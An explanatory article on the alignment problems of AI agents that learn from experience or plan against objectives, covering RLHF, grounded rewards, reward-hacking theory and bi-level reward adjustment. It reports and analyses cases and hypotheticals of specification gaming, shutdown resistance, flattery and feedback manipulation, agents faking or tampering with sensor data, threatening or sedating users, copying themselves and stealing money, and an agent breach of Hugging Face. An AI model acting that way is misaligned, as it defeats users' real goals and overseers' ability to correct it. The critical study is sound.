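# Aligning AI agents that learn from experience or plan against objectives

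## What imitating humans contributes to alignment, and two programmes that do without it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend. This is easier for language models such as those behind ChatGPT, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote, which gives them broadly human habits of speech, reasoning and conduct. Only then do developers train the models with a reward, and they have usually tried to keep each model's behaviour close to what it was before that step.

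Two research programmes aim to build powerful agents whose behaviour does not come from imitating human text. Yann LeCun, known for his work on deep learning, wants machines that learn how the world works and then plan their actions against an objective. David Silver, who led the research behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want agents that learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Researchers in both programmes have to get the agent's goals from somewhere other than human example. Critics argue that this brings back goal-specification problems that alignment researchers have known about for years.

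### Agents, rewards and plans

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts, observes the result and acts again. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. A learner driver is an agent in this sense, and her policy is whatever she has learned so far about when to brake and turn.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a single number, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to more reward. The aim is to maximise the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below one. Control engineers tend to minimise a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed.

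Rewards often arrive late. In backgammon, an agent makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, so it needs a way to tell good positions from bad ones during the game. It can use a value function, which is its learned estimate of the reward still to come. Temporal difference learning is one way to learn these estimates. It moves each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the position that followed, so the agent can learn before the game ends. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, credit this method with the breakthrough to superhuman backgammon.

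A world model learns to predict how the state of the world changes after an action. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a teenager who has never driven over snow but knows, without having to crash first, that snow is slippery and that driving too aggressively will end in a skid.

To plan, the agent uses the predictor to work out where a possible sequence of actions leads, adds up the predicted reward or cost, and tries other sequences until it finds one that scores well. It carries out the first action of that sequence, observes the result, and plans again. Since the agent can only search a limited number of steps ahead, a value function can estimate the reward or cost beyond the last predicted step.

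### How today's language models get their goals

The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, adjusting the model to give a higher probability to each word that came next. Nobody has given the model a goal at this stage. It tends to continue text as the writers in its training data would have done. This set of tendencies is the human-imitation prior, called a "prior" because it is there before any reward.

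A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant because it will continue a swindler's letter as fluently as a doctor's. Developers therefore fine-tune it on sample conversations and then ask people which of two answers they prefer. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that tends to give the preferred answer a higher score. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce answers that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

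Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used a version with a penalty in 2019, and Long Ouyang and colleagues carried it over to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. In its basic form, training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt and y is the policy's answer to it. The first term, E[r(x, y)], is the average score that the reward model gives to those answers. In the second term, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, normally the pretrained model after its light fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new policy favours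 answers that were improbable under the old one. The E in front averages the divergence over prompts. The number β sets how much weight the divergence gets relative to the score.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The policy starts from the old model's probabilities and reweights them by reward. Suppose the old model gives a plain answer 99 times in 100 and a peculiar one once, and the reward model scores the peculiar answer two points higher. The best policy gives the peculiar answer about 7 per cent of the time with β at 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with β at 0.2. It never gives an answer that the old model would never give, however high the score.

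The penalty is useful because the reward model's scores mean little for text very different from the answers it was trained on. A policy optimized strongly enough for those scores will find text that scores well but that no human rater would like.

RLHF also made many older techniques unnecessary. According to Silver and Sutton, human experts replaced machine-estimated values, strong priors from human data reduced the need for exploration, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models. An agent that gives up human data again needs estimated values, exploration and world models.

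Since InstructGPT, developers have also begun training language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests. Some have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits it on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. So language models differ from the two programmes partly in degree, and changes in how language models are trained have been narrowing the difference.

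### What the human-imitation prior supplies

Human data contributes to model safety in at least three separate ways, and an agent built differently could lose one and keep another.

The most familiar contribution is ordinary default behaviour. Instructions leave nearly everything unsaid: someone who asks an assistant to find a cheaper electricity supplier does not also tell it not to forge a signature or threaten the call-centre staff. No reward function has a term for every such possibility either. A language model mostly avoids these things because people doing similar errands in its training text mostly avoid them. But people also write about fraud, revenge and clinging to power, and a model can imitate those too.

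A model also learns from human text what instructions mean. A system that has read many requests and responses can work out that "clear the table" does not mean sweeping the plates onto the floor. But it can understand what people want without being motivated to do it, as a con artist can. An agent could have this knowledge in its world model and still act on a reward that does not reflect it. A designer could also use a language model's understanding to construct the reward for a second agent that had never imitated anyone. In Silver and Sutton's own proposal, a neural network turns a user's stated goal into a reward, and that network would have to get its understanding of the user's words from some source.

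The KL term and the human-like reference model together limit how far optimisation strays. This limit is the easiest of these contributions to measure, but an engineer might reasonably hesitate to rely on it too heavily, because the penalty depends on how improbable an action is, not how harmful. If the reference model would choose an action one time in a thousand, a policy that always chooses it incurs a penalty of β times ln 1000, or about 6.9β, whether the action is using an odd adjective or deleting a customer database. A large enough reward outweighs this penalty. The limit's usefulness also depends on the reference model being human-like, since the same formula with a randomly initialised network as π_ref would keep the agent close to behaviour of no value.

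Silver and Sutton object to this closeness to human behaviour because they think it limits capability. They argue that an agent that learns from human judgement cannot discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate, and that existing human data by definition does not contain new theorems or technologies. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, they suggest, might have explained a physical problem in animist terms. People moved past such ideas by forming hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

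Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that earned a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system. The example supports the claim that experience can take an agent well beyond its human data. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because a formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so the agent can hardly earn reward without doing what its designers intended.

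### How a goal goes wrong

Most goals have no equivalent of a proof checker to verify that they have been met. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, but still scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

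This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The agent did not malfunction. People race, so a policy that stayed close to human play would probably have raced too, and the imitation prior would have compensated for the designers' mistake.

Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is right. The agent learns a goal that agrees with the reward during training but departs from it in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran competently past it to the end. It had learned to go right, and the researchers could not have detected this from its training scores,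 because going right and getting the coin earned the same reward during training.

The third difficulty concerns agents that plan well. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. If the robot is intelligent enough, it can predict that it won't deliver the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a drive for survival. The same reasoning applies to almost any other errand. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

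Russell's argument applies only if the robot plans, its world model is good enough to include its own off switch, and its objective contains nothing that outweighs the advantage of resisting shutdown. Both research programmes are trying to meet the first two conditions, and they disagree with the critics largely about the third.

### The two programmes

LeCun set out his design in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, had published a preview that February. He starts by asking why, in Meta AI's comparison, a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while automated driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and still drive less reliably. His answer is that the teenager already has a world model, acquired mostly by watching.

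He wants machines to acquire one in a similar way, largely from video and to a lesser extent by acting. He favours a method called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which converts two consecutive stretches of video into abstract representations and learns to predict the second representation from the first. JEPA can discard detail that it cannot predict, much as a driver has to anticipate what other cars will do but can ignore the leaves on the roadside trees.

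The world model is one of six modules. Four others estimate the current state of the world, keep track of it in memory, propose actions and configure the system for the task at hand. The sixth computes a cost, part of which the designers fix. LeCun later called this kind of system objective-driven AI. It chooses what to do at run time by searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. Meta AI acknowledged that much was still undefined, including how to train the module that configures the others.

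Silver and Sutton's text, a preprint of a chapter for the MIT Press book *Designing an Intelligence*, dates from April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn continuously over months or years, whereas a chatbot typically carries little from one conversation to the next. These agents would act through software and instruments as well as dialogue, and might reason in forms unlike human language. Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions, such as a user's exam results, rather than from an expert judging the actions beforehand.

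Silver and Sutton's programme also includes world models and planning, so its difference from LeCun's is more one of emphasis than of learning versus planning. Their agent learns what to do from the reward it collects while acting. LeCun's agent learns how the world behaves, mostly by observation, and applies its cost functions when it makes a decision.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human modes of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, and that agents acting alone for long periods leave people fewer opportunities to intervene. Some critics make the much stronger claim that an agent trained without human data would by default be indifferent to people.

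### Who is building them in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs), has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The encyclopedia entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* cites a March 2026 New York Times report of a $3.5 billion valuation and says a saleable product is unlikely for around five years. Alex LeBrun is chief executive, which leaves LeCun free to direct the science, according to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*. On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that can "plan action sequences to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails", and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among their intended uses.

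While still at Meta, LeCun described the aim as systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning", in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He has since dismissed warnings about AI risk. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told her, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. On its own, that remark could describe specification gaming. LeCun concludes from it that such incidents are "totally preventable" by better engineering.

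Sutton's company, Oak Lab, is the newest. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded it in 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI firm of the video-game programmer John Carmack. They aim to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports that their methods learn from experience one step at a time, without storing or replaying data. They base this approach on what they call the big world hypothesis, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* summarises as the view that the world is too large for any model to learn in advance. Neither outlet gives a funding figure. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the pair called synthetic data "a big mistake".

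Silver has the most money to spend. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was founded in November 2025 and raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment to date (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Four of the six people who joined him as "cofounders" had been his colleagues at Google DeepMind. The company had no product in June, when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

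Ineffable Intelligence's plan is also stricter than the 2025 chapter, which allowed for agents that use language models while planning and cited AlphaProof, which started from human-written proofs, as a success. Writing as investors in the company, Huang and Lin describe in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills upwards, with "no pre-training".

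## Rewards taken from the environment

Suppose a health assistant proposes an exercise programme. Under RLHF, a rater reads the proposal and decides whether it looks good before anyone has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this human prejudgement. They want to replace it with grounded rewards, computed from measured consequences in the environment. The health assistant's reward could be based on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity over the following months. An agent working on global warming could get its reward from carbon dioxide levels, and one designing materials from tensile strength.

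### What counts as a grounded reward

A person can also supply a grounded reward by reporting the consequences of an agent's actions. Silver and Sutton give the examples of a user who says whether a cake was tasty or how much a headache hurts. An expert who reads the cake recipe can only predict the result. Similarly, a user who gives a chatbot's headache advice a thumbs-up as soon as she has read it is prejudging it, but her feedback is grounded if she reports a week later how many headaches she has had. Such reports have a weakness, though, because an agent that talks to her every day can influence how she describes her headaches as well as the headaches themselves.

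Automatically checked answers also fit the definition. When a language model writes a program that is tested automatically, the result is a consequence of what the model wrote and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. But a proof checker directly checks what the designers want, while a heart-rate monitor only provides evidence of fitness. Beta blockers, for example, lower resting heart rate without improving fitness. The word "grounded" describes where a number comes from, so a grounded number can still fail to measure what the user cares about.

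### The ceiling argument

Silver and Sutton's case for grounded rewards runs roughly as follows:

1. A rater who judges an action in advance can reward only what she recognises as good.
2. An agent that learns from her judgements therefore cannot discover strategies that she fails to appreciate.
3. A measured consequence is the same whether or not anyone understood the strategy behind it.
4. So an agent needs grounded rewards if it is to go far beyond human knowledge.

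People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found, so the ceiling is higher than the rater's own ability. Silver and Sutton allow for exceptions, saying that prejudgement "usually" leads to a ceiling. DeepMind's AlphaZero supports their view. It learned board games by playing against itself, rewarded only for the final result, and found strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play. If grandmasters had scored its moves one at a time, they would probably have marked down some of the best ones.

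The argument is about capability, but it raises a problem for alignment. A rater who rejects strategies she doesn't understand will reject some brilliant ones and some dangerous ones, and removing her lets both through. Losing this check would matter more if raters were reliable, but they catch the most obvious mistakes in a reward and miss others. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), language models trained with RLHF frequently exploit flaws in their learned reward functions.

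Grounded rewards can also be slow to arrive. Silver and Sutton note that trials of a new drug cannot finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. But the delays also give engineers a reason to train on something quicker, such as a simulator or an early indicator of success, which makes the reward a less direct measure of the goal.

### AlphaProof and exact checking

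Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe its training in more detail in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. They first pretrained a network on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 individual steps from human-written proofs. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into about 80 million problems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these problems and learned from the attempts that Lean verified.

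These figures count proof steps and problems, so they may not conflict with the hundred thousand human proofs that Silver and Sutton mention. But they show that AlphaProof started from a lot of human material, so its success isn't evidence that an agent can do without any human data.

AlphaProof received a reward of −1 for each step of a proof, which favours short proofs. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of an unfinished part of a proof, so the designers still had to close a loophole by making the training environment reject any step that relied on it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of computation. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

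Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the mathematician had in mind. Hubert and colleagues point out that this didn't matter during training, because a badly translated problem is still a valid problem to practise on. At the Olympiad the translations had to be accurate, and human experts did them by hand. A fitness agent would also need a translation, from "improve my fitness" into a formula, and Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to produce it. If the network gets the formula wrong, no later check will catch the error, because the agent is trained only to score well on that formula.

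Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards, but they expect agents that act in the real world, with flexible rewards, to do so. AlphaProof's success doesn't test this expectation, because proving a given statement is itself a closed problem. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics would also require building new theories, and that giving a machine a sense of which results are interesting or beautiful, qualities a proof checker can't score, remains an open question.

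Some practical goals are closer to theorem proving than others. A laboratory can measure a new alloy's strength by pulling it until it breaks, which gives the designer most of the information they want, though not whether the alloy is poisonous. Carbon dioxide levels are harder to use safely as a reward, because an agent could reduce emissions by causing a deep recession, and even accurate carbon dioxide readings would not reveal that harm.

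### "Reward is enough"

The idea that a simple measured reward could produce a very capable agent predates the 2025 chapter. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. It hypothesises that abilities such as perception, language and planning will emerge when an agent pursues almost any one reward in a rich enough environment, and distinguishes this from the older reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express any goal.

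Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel that acts to minimise hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to store them, remember the places and mislead rivals. In another of their examples, an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools, quarry rock and found a pebble-collecting corporation. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may not depend much on which reward is chosen.

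They present this as good news, since a designer doesn't need a carefully constructed reward to get an intelligent agent. But it also means that a badly wrong reward can produce an intelligent agent. The pebble collector is also an example of instrumental convergence. Nobody asked it to acquire a company and a workforce, but it does so because they help it collect pebbles.

The hypothesis is also about which abilities an agent will have, and the agent may not use them for what a user wants, just as a squirrel buries nuts only for itself. This is why Silver and Sutton concede in the 2025 chapter that pursuing a single reward doesn't seem to meet the requirements of a general-purpose AI, which users must be able to steer towards whatever they want. They propose to address this with the neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward, drawing on the agent's interactions with both the user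 and the environment. The reward might be a function of heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who asks to get fitter, or exam results for one who asks to learn Spanish.

### A fitness agent and a Spanish exam

Silver and Sutton give no formula for the fitness reward, but a simple one is enough to see how it might go wrong:

reward = 0.5 × (steps ÷ 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep ÷ 8)

An agent that coaches the user honestly might get her to walk 8,000 steps and sleep seven hours a day. That earns 0.40 for the steps and about 0.44 for the sleep, or 0.84 in total. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning agents, suggests other ways to score well. The agent could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker, or drug her so that she sleeps. The scores below use made-up but plausible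 readings.

| What the agent brings about | Steps recorded | Hours of sleep | Reward | Reward with steps capped at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest coaching | 8,000 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Ideal honest coaching | 10,000 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tracker on a shaking machine | 40,000 | 7 | 2.44 | 0.94 |
| Tracker on a shaking machine, user sedated | 40,000 | 14 | 2.88 | 1.38 |

The cap, which is the obvious fix, reduces the shaking machine's advantage over ordinary coaching from 1.60 to 0.10. The machine still does better unless the coaching is close to ideal, and ideal coaching depends on a person who may not want to walk. Capping sleep at eight hours as well removes the benefit of sedation. The best honest and dishonest results then tie at 1.00, but the dishonest one takes less work.

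An engineer could also require a heart rate that fits the steps, which would rule out the machine. The agent might then give the tracker to somebody who likes running, or write believable numbers into the app's database. Byrnes compares this kind of patching to the "nearest unblocked strategy" described in a 2016 essay, where the designer forbids one bad plan and the agent moves to the next best one. Better sensors won't help with another of his examples, in which the agent forces the user to exercise under threat of death, because she really does take the steps.

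Part of the problem comes from adding the terms together, because a huge number of steps can make up for a bad night's sleep. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022), a reply to the 2021 paper, argues against relying on a single number. The alternative is a vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective. A fitness agent with separate targets for steps and sleep could not trade one for the other as freely, but separate targets would not correct a false step count.

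A Spanish exam is better protected against cheating than a step counter. Examiners have dealt with human cheats for generations, and they check identities, seal the papers and watch the candidates. If an agent of modest ability is rewarded for a pupil's mark, the easiest way to improve it may well be to teach her Spanish. The agent might also drill her on past papers until she can pass without being able to hold a simple conversation, but human tutors are known to do this too, and it is fairly harmless.

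An agent that can plan over years and act outside the lesson can find more ways to obtain the same reward. Byrnes imagines a user who sets the goal of learning Spanish over the next five years. The agent could make copies of itself to earn or steal money around the world, since money might help it hire tutors or fund research into language teaching. It could also bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

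These scenarios assume an agent with a good understanding of the world, the means to act on it, and a reward that doesn't penalize theft or threats. A chatbot that can only offer advice couldn't carry out most of them. The agents Silver and Sutton propose would operate software and laboratory instruments for months at a time, so they would have at least the means to act.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

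The fitness formula is a proxy reward, one that stands in for what the user really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe to optimise. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the proxy, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

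J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ improves the proxy score but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, so improving the proxy score never makes the true result worse.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the designer rewards the robot for the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy is unhackable as long as the robot can't partly clean a room. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, even though that is worth more. A designer can safely leave out details only if together they matter no more than any single detail kept in.

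The safe case disappears when the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic nine times out of ten and cleans nothing otherwise. Its expected score is 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen instead, it scores 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy above the second, although the second has the higher true reward.

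Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

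Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later occasions counting for less. We can picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Each reward function defines a direction and ranks policies by how far they lie in that direction. If two reward functions define even slightly different directions, and the agent can adjust its behaviour in small steps, some adjustment will raise the policy in one ranking and lower it in the other.

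Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps, but limiting it to policies that score close to the maximum, or to policies that are almost free of randomness, does not. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. However, the proof constructs this proxy by altering the true reward until two policies tie, and a designer who could write down the true reward would have little need for a proxy.

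The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Its definition of hackable is very strict, "arguably too strict" according to the paper, because it treats a tiny error in ranking policies the same as a disastrous one. It also counts cases where a policy does very well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change, even though training is unlikely to produce such a policy. A hackable proxy may never be hacked, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that it will be.

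The result weakens the hope that an agent can be given a narrow task without accounting for the rest of human values. A reward for fitness alone is a proxy for everything the user cares about, and is bound to be hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. This advice is hard to apply to Silver and Sutton's agents because they keep learning after deployment, so the policy in use a year later is not the one that passed validation.

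*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a looser definition. It starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy produces a worse true result than the base policy did. This is closer to the everyday meaning of the term. It also explains how a sensible proxy can fail. Step counts correlate with fitness among people who wear their trackers on their wrists, but not when the trackers are attached to paint shakers. Guarantees are possible under this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) contains a proof that optimising its repaired reward cannot leave the agent worse than the base policy. But the guarantee is only as good as the base policy, and an agent that has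 never imitated people has no obvious human-like policy to use.

### Gaming as agents become more capable

Experiments can measure how often gaming happens. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored the results by a separate "true" reward. Four proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, four used the wrong quantity to represent the goal, and one measured traffic speed on only part of the road.

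Pan and colleagues varied the agents' capability by changing the size of their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In some tests they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. Most of the proxies were measured consequences, such as average traffic speed or the use of intensive care beds, so they were grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense.

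Gaming lowered the true reward for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, and larger networks behaved quite differently from smaller ones. In the clearest case, a car had to join a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. With smaller networks, the car merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The motorway traffic no longer had to slow down, and because it greatly outnumbered the cars trying to join, average speed rose. Average journey time also rose, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

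A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen nothing wrong. Checking whether the proxy usually agreed with the true reward would not have helped much either, since Pan and colleagues found gaming even where the two were strongly correlated. The motorway case was the only one with a negative correlation.

The total of five may overstate the problem. In the insulin simulation, larger networks were better at preventing dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because their true reward was the patient's expected cost, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Many patients would choose the safer treatment. Similarly, the larger epidemic model kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low by acting early, but it failed on political cost, which the proxy had left out. The traffic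 results are more convincing, because being stuck on a slip road is clearly bad for drivers.

The remaining four proxies caused no such drop as networks grew. In one Riverraid test, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and measured the ordinary game score. Better agents survived longer and scored more points, although a few exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Another Riverraid proxy caused harm when agents trained for longer, but not when their networks were larger. Greater capability can make a flawed reward more dangerous, and network size is only a rough measure of capability.

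Pan and colleagues also tried to detect gaming without access to the true reward. They compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had verified, and flagged agents that behaved very differently. Every detector they tried scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50. The method would be even harder to use on Silver and Sutton's agents, which are supposed to find strategies that no human has thought of and so should look unusual even when they are behaving well.

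*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed objective provably leads to catastrophe once an agent is capable enough, while limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. Such a limit would be hard to reconcile with Silver and Sutton's programme, which aims at superhuman ability. But they don't propose to keep the objective fixed, since they expect user feedback to change the reward as the agent learns.

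## Adjusting the reward by user feedback

A reward function can start out badly aligned with what the user wants. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user's reactions change it while the agent works, so that the user can correct mistakes as they appear. They sketch the idea in two paragraphs and a footnote, without a formula.

### How the two levels work

Take the user who asked for help with her fitness. The scheme would run roughly as follows:

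1. A neural network receives her request, her conversations with the agent and the readings from her devices, and outputs a reward. At first it might weight steps and sleep equally.
2. The agent learns to collect as much of this reward as it can.
3. After a while, the user reports how satisfied she is. She may be annoyed that the agent keeps sending her out for walks at eleven at night.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to favour behaviour that she would rate more highly, perhaps by making sleep count for more.
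5. The agent goes on learning from the new reward, and the cycle repeats.

In bi-level reward adjustment, the agent optimises a reward at the lower level, and the user's feedback tunes that reward at the upper level. This method is attractive because the user needs to give very little feedback. For example, her watch produces readings all day, and one complaint about late walks can change what the agent learns from all of them.

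If w stands for the network's weights and r_w for the reward they produce, the problem is to choose w to maximise

F(π_w), where π_w = argmax_π E[ r_w(s₀, a₀) + γ r_w(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_w(s₂, a₂) + … ]

In the second part, the agent picks π_w, the policy π with the highest expected total of r_w, discounted by γ as before. F(π_w) is the average feedback that the user gives when the agent follows π_w. She rates only the behaviour that the weights lead to.

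*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) studies a problem of this form and treats RLHF as a special case. It points out that the feedback always depends on the policy that the current reward produced. When w changes, the agent behaves differently, and the old ratings describe its earlier behaviour. Earlier RLHF methods ignored this dependence. Accounting for it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63 per cent on simulated robot tasks.

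The calculation is demanding because the algorithm has to estimate how the best policy would shift if w changed slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues approximate the best policy by running a limited number of training steps. Working with a real person adds another difficulty, because she lives through each week only once and can't rate two versions of it.

### 168 actions and one score

If the agent acts once an hour and the user gives it a satisfaction score out of ten every Sunday, it takes 168 actions (24 × 7) before each correction.

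A score of 5 doesn't identify which of the 168 actions annoyed her. If the reward were a weighted sum of 100 measurements, a year's scores would be too few to determine the weights, even if they were all consistent. The developer could pool scores from many users, but the reward would then suit the average user better than this one. If the agent emailed her employer on Tuesday to ask for shorter working hours, a low score on Sunday may stop it from doing so again, but the employer will already have received the email.

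Suppose she currently gives the agent a 6. Better service, such as a training plan that fits her week, would raise the score to 7. Flattery, such as telling her every morning that she looks fitter, would raise it to 8. The upper level optimizes for the highest score, so it favors weights that lead to flattery. The reward network takes her conversations as input, so it can easily come to reward the agent for her pleased replies.

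A more accurate algorithm makes this worse. A crude algorithm might stop at the better training plan, which scores 7 and would do her some good, while an exact one will find the option that scores 8.

Maximising the score over a longer period may help. Suppose flattery earns 8 a week for four weeks, then 4 a week once she notices that the stairs still leave her out of breath. Over ten weeks it averages 5.6, compared with 7 for better service. An algorithm that maximises the ten-week average would choose better service, but one that maximises next Sunday's score would choose flattery.

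### The footnote, and what remains unspecified

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton note that one can also treat human feedback as the agent's single overall reward. To earn it, the agent builds and optimises the reward based on measurements such as heart rate and sleep.

The difference affects what the agent has reason to do. An agent that optimises only a reward based on steps and sleep gains nothing directly from a high score on Sunday. If the score is its overall objective, it has reason to do anything that raises the score, including asking for it just after good news. Byrnes doubts that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent. He argues that under the footnote's version, the agent could get more reward by forcing the user to give positive feedback, or by changing her so that she does.

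Even an agent that optimises only the lower-level reward may have an indirect reason to influence the score. If it plans months ahead and expects future versions of the reward to apply to it, it would benefit from steering the user towards a version that is easy to satisfy.

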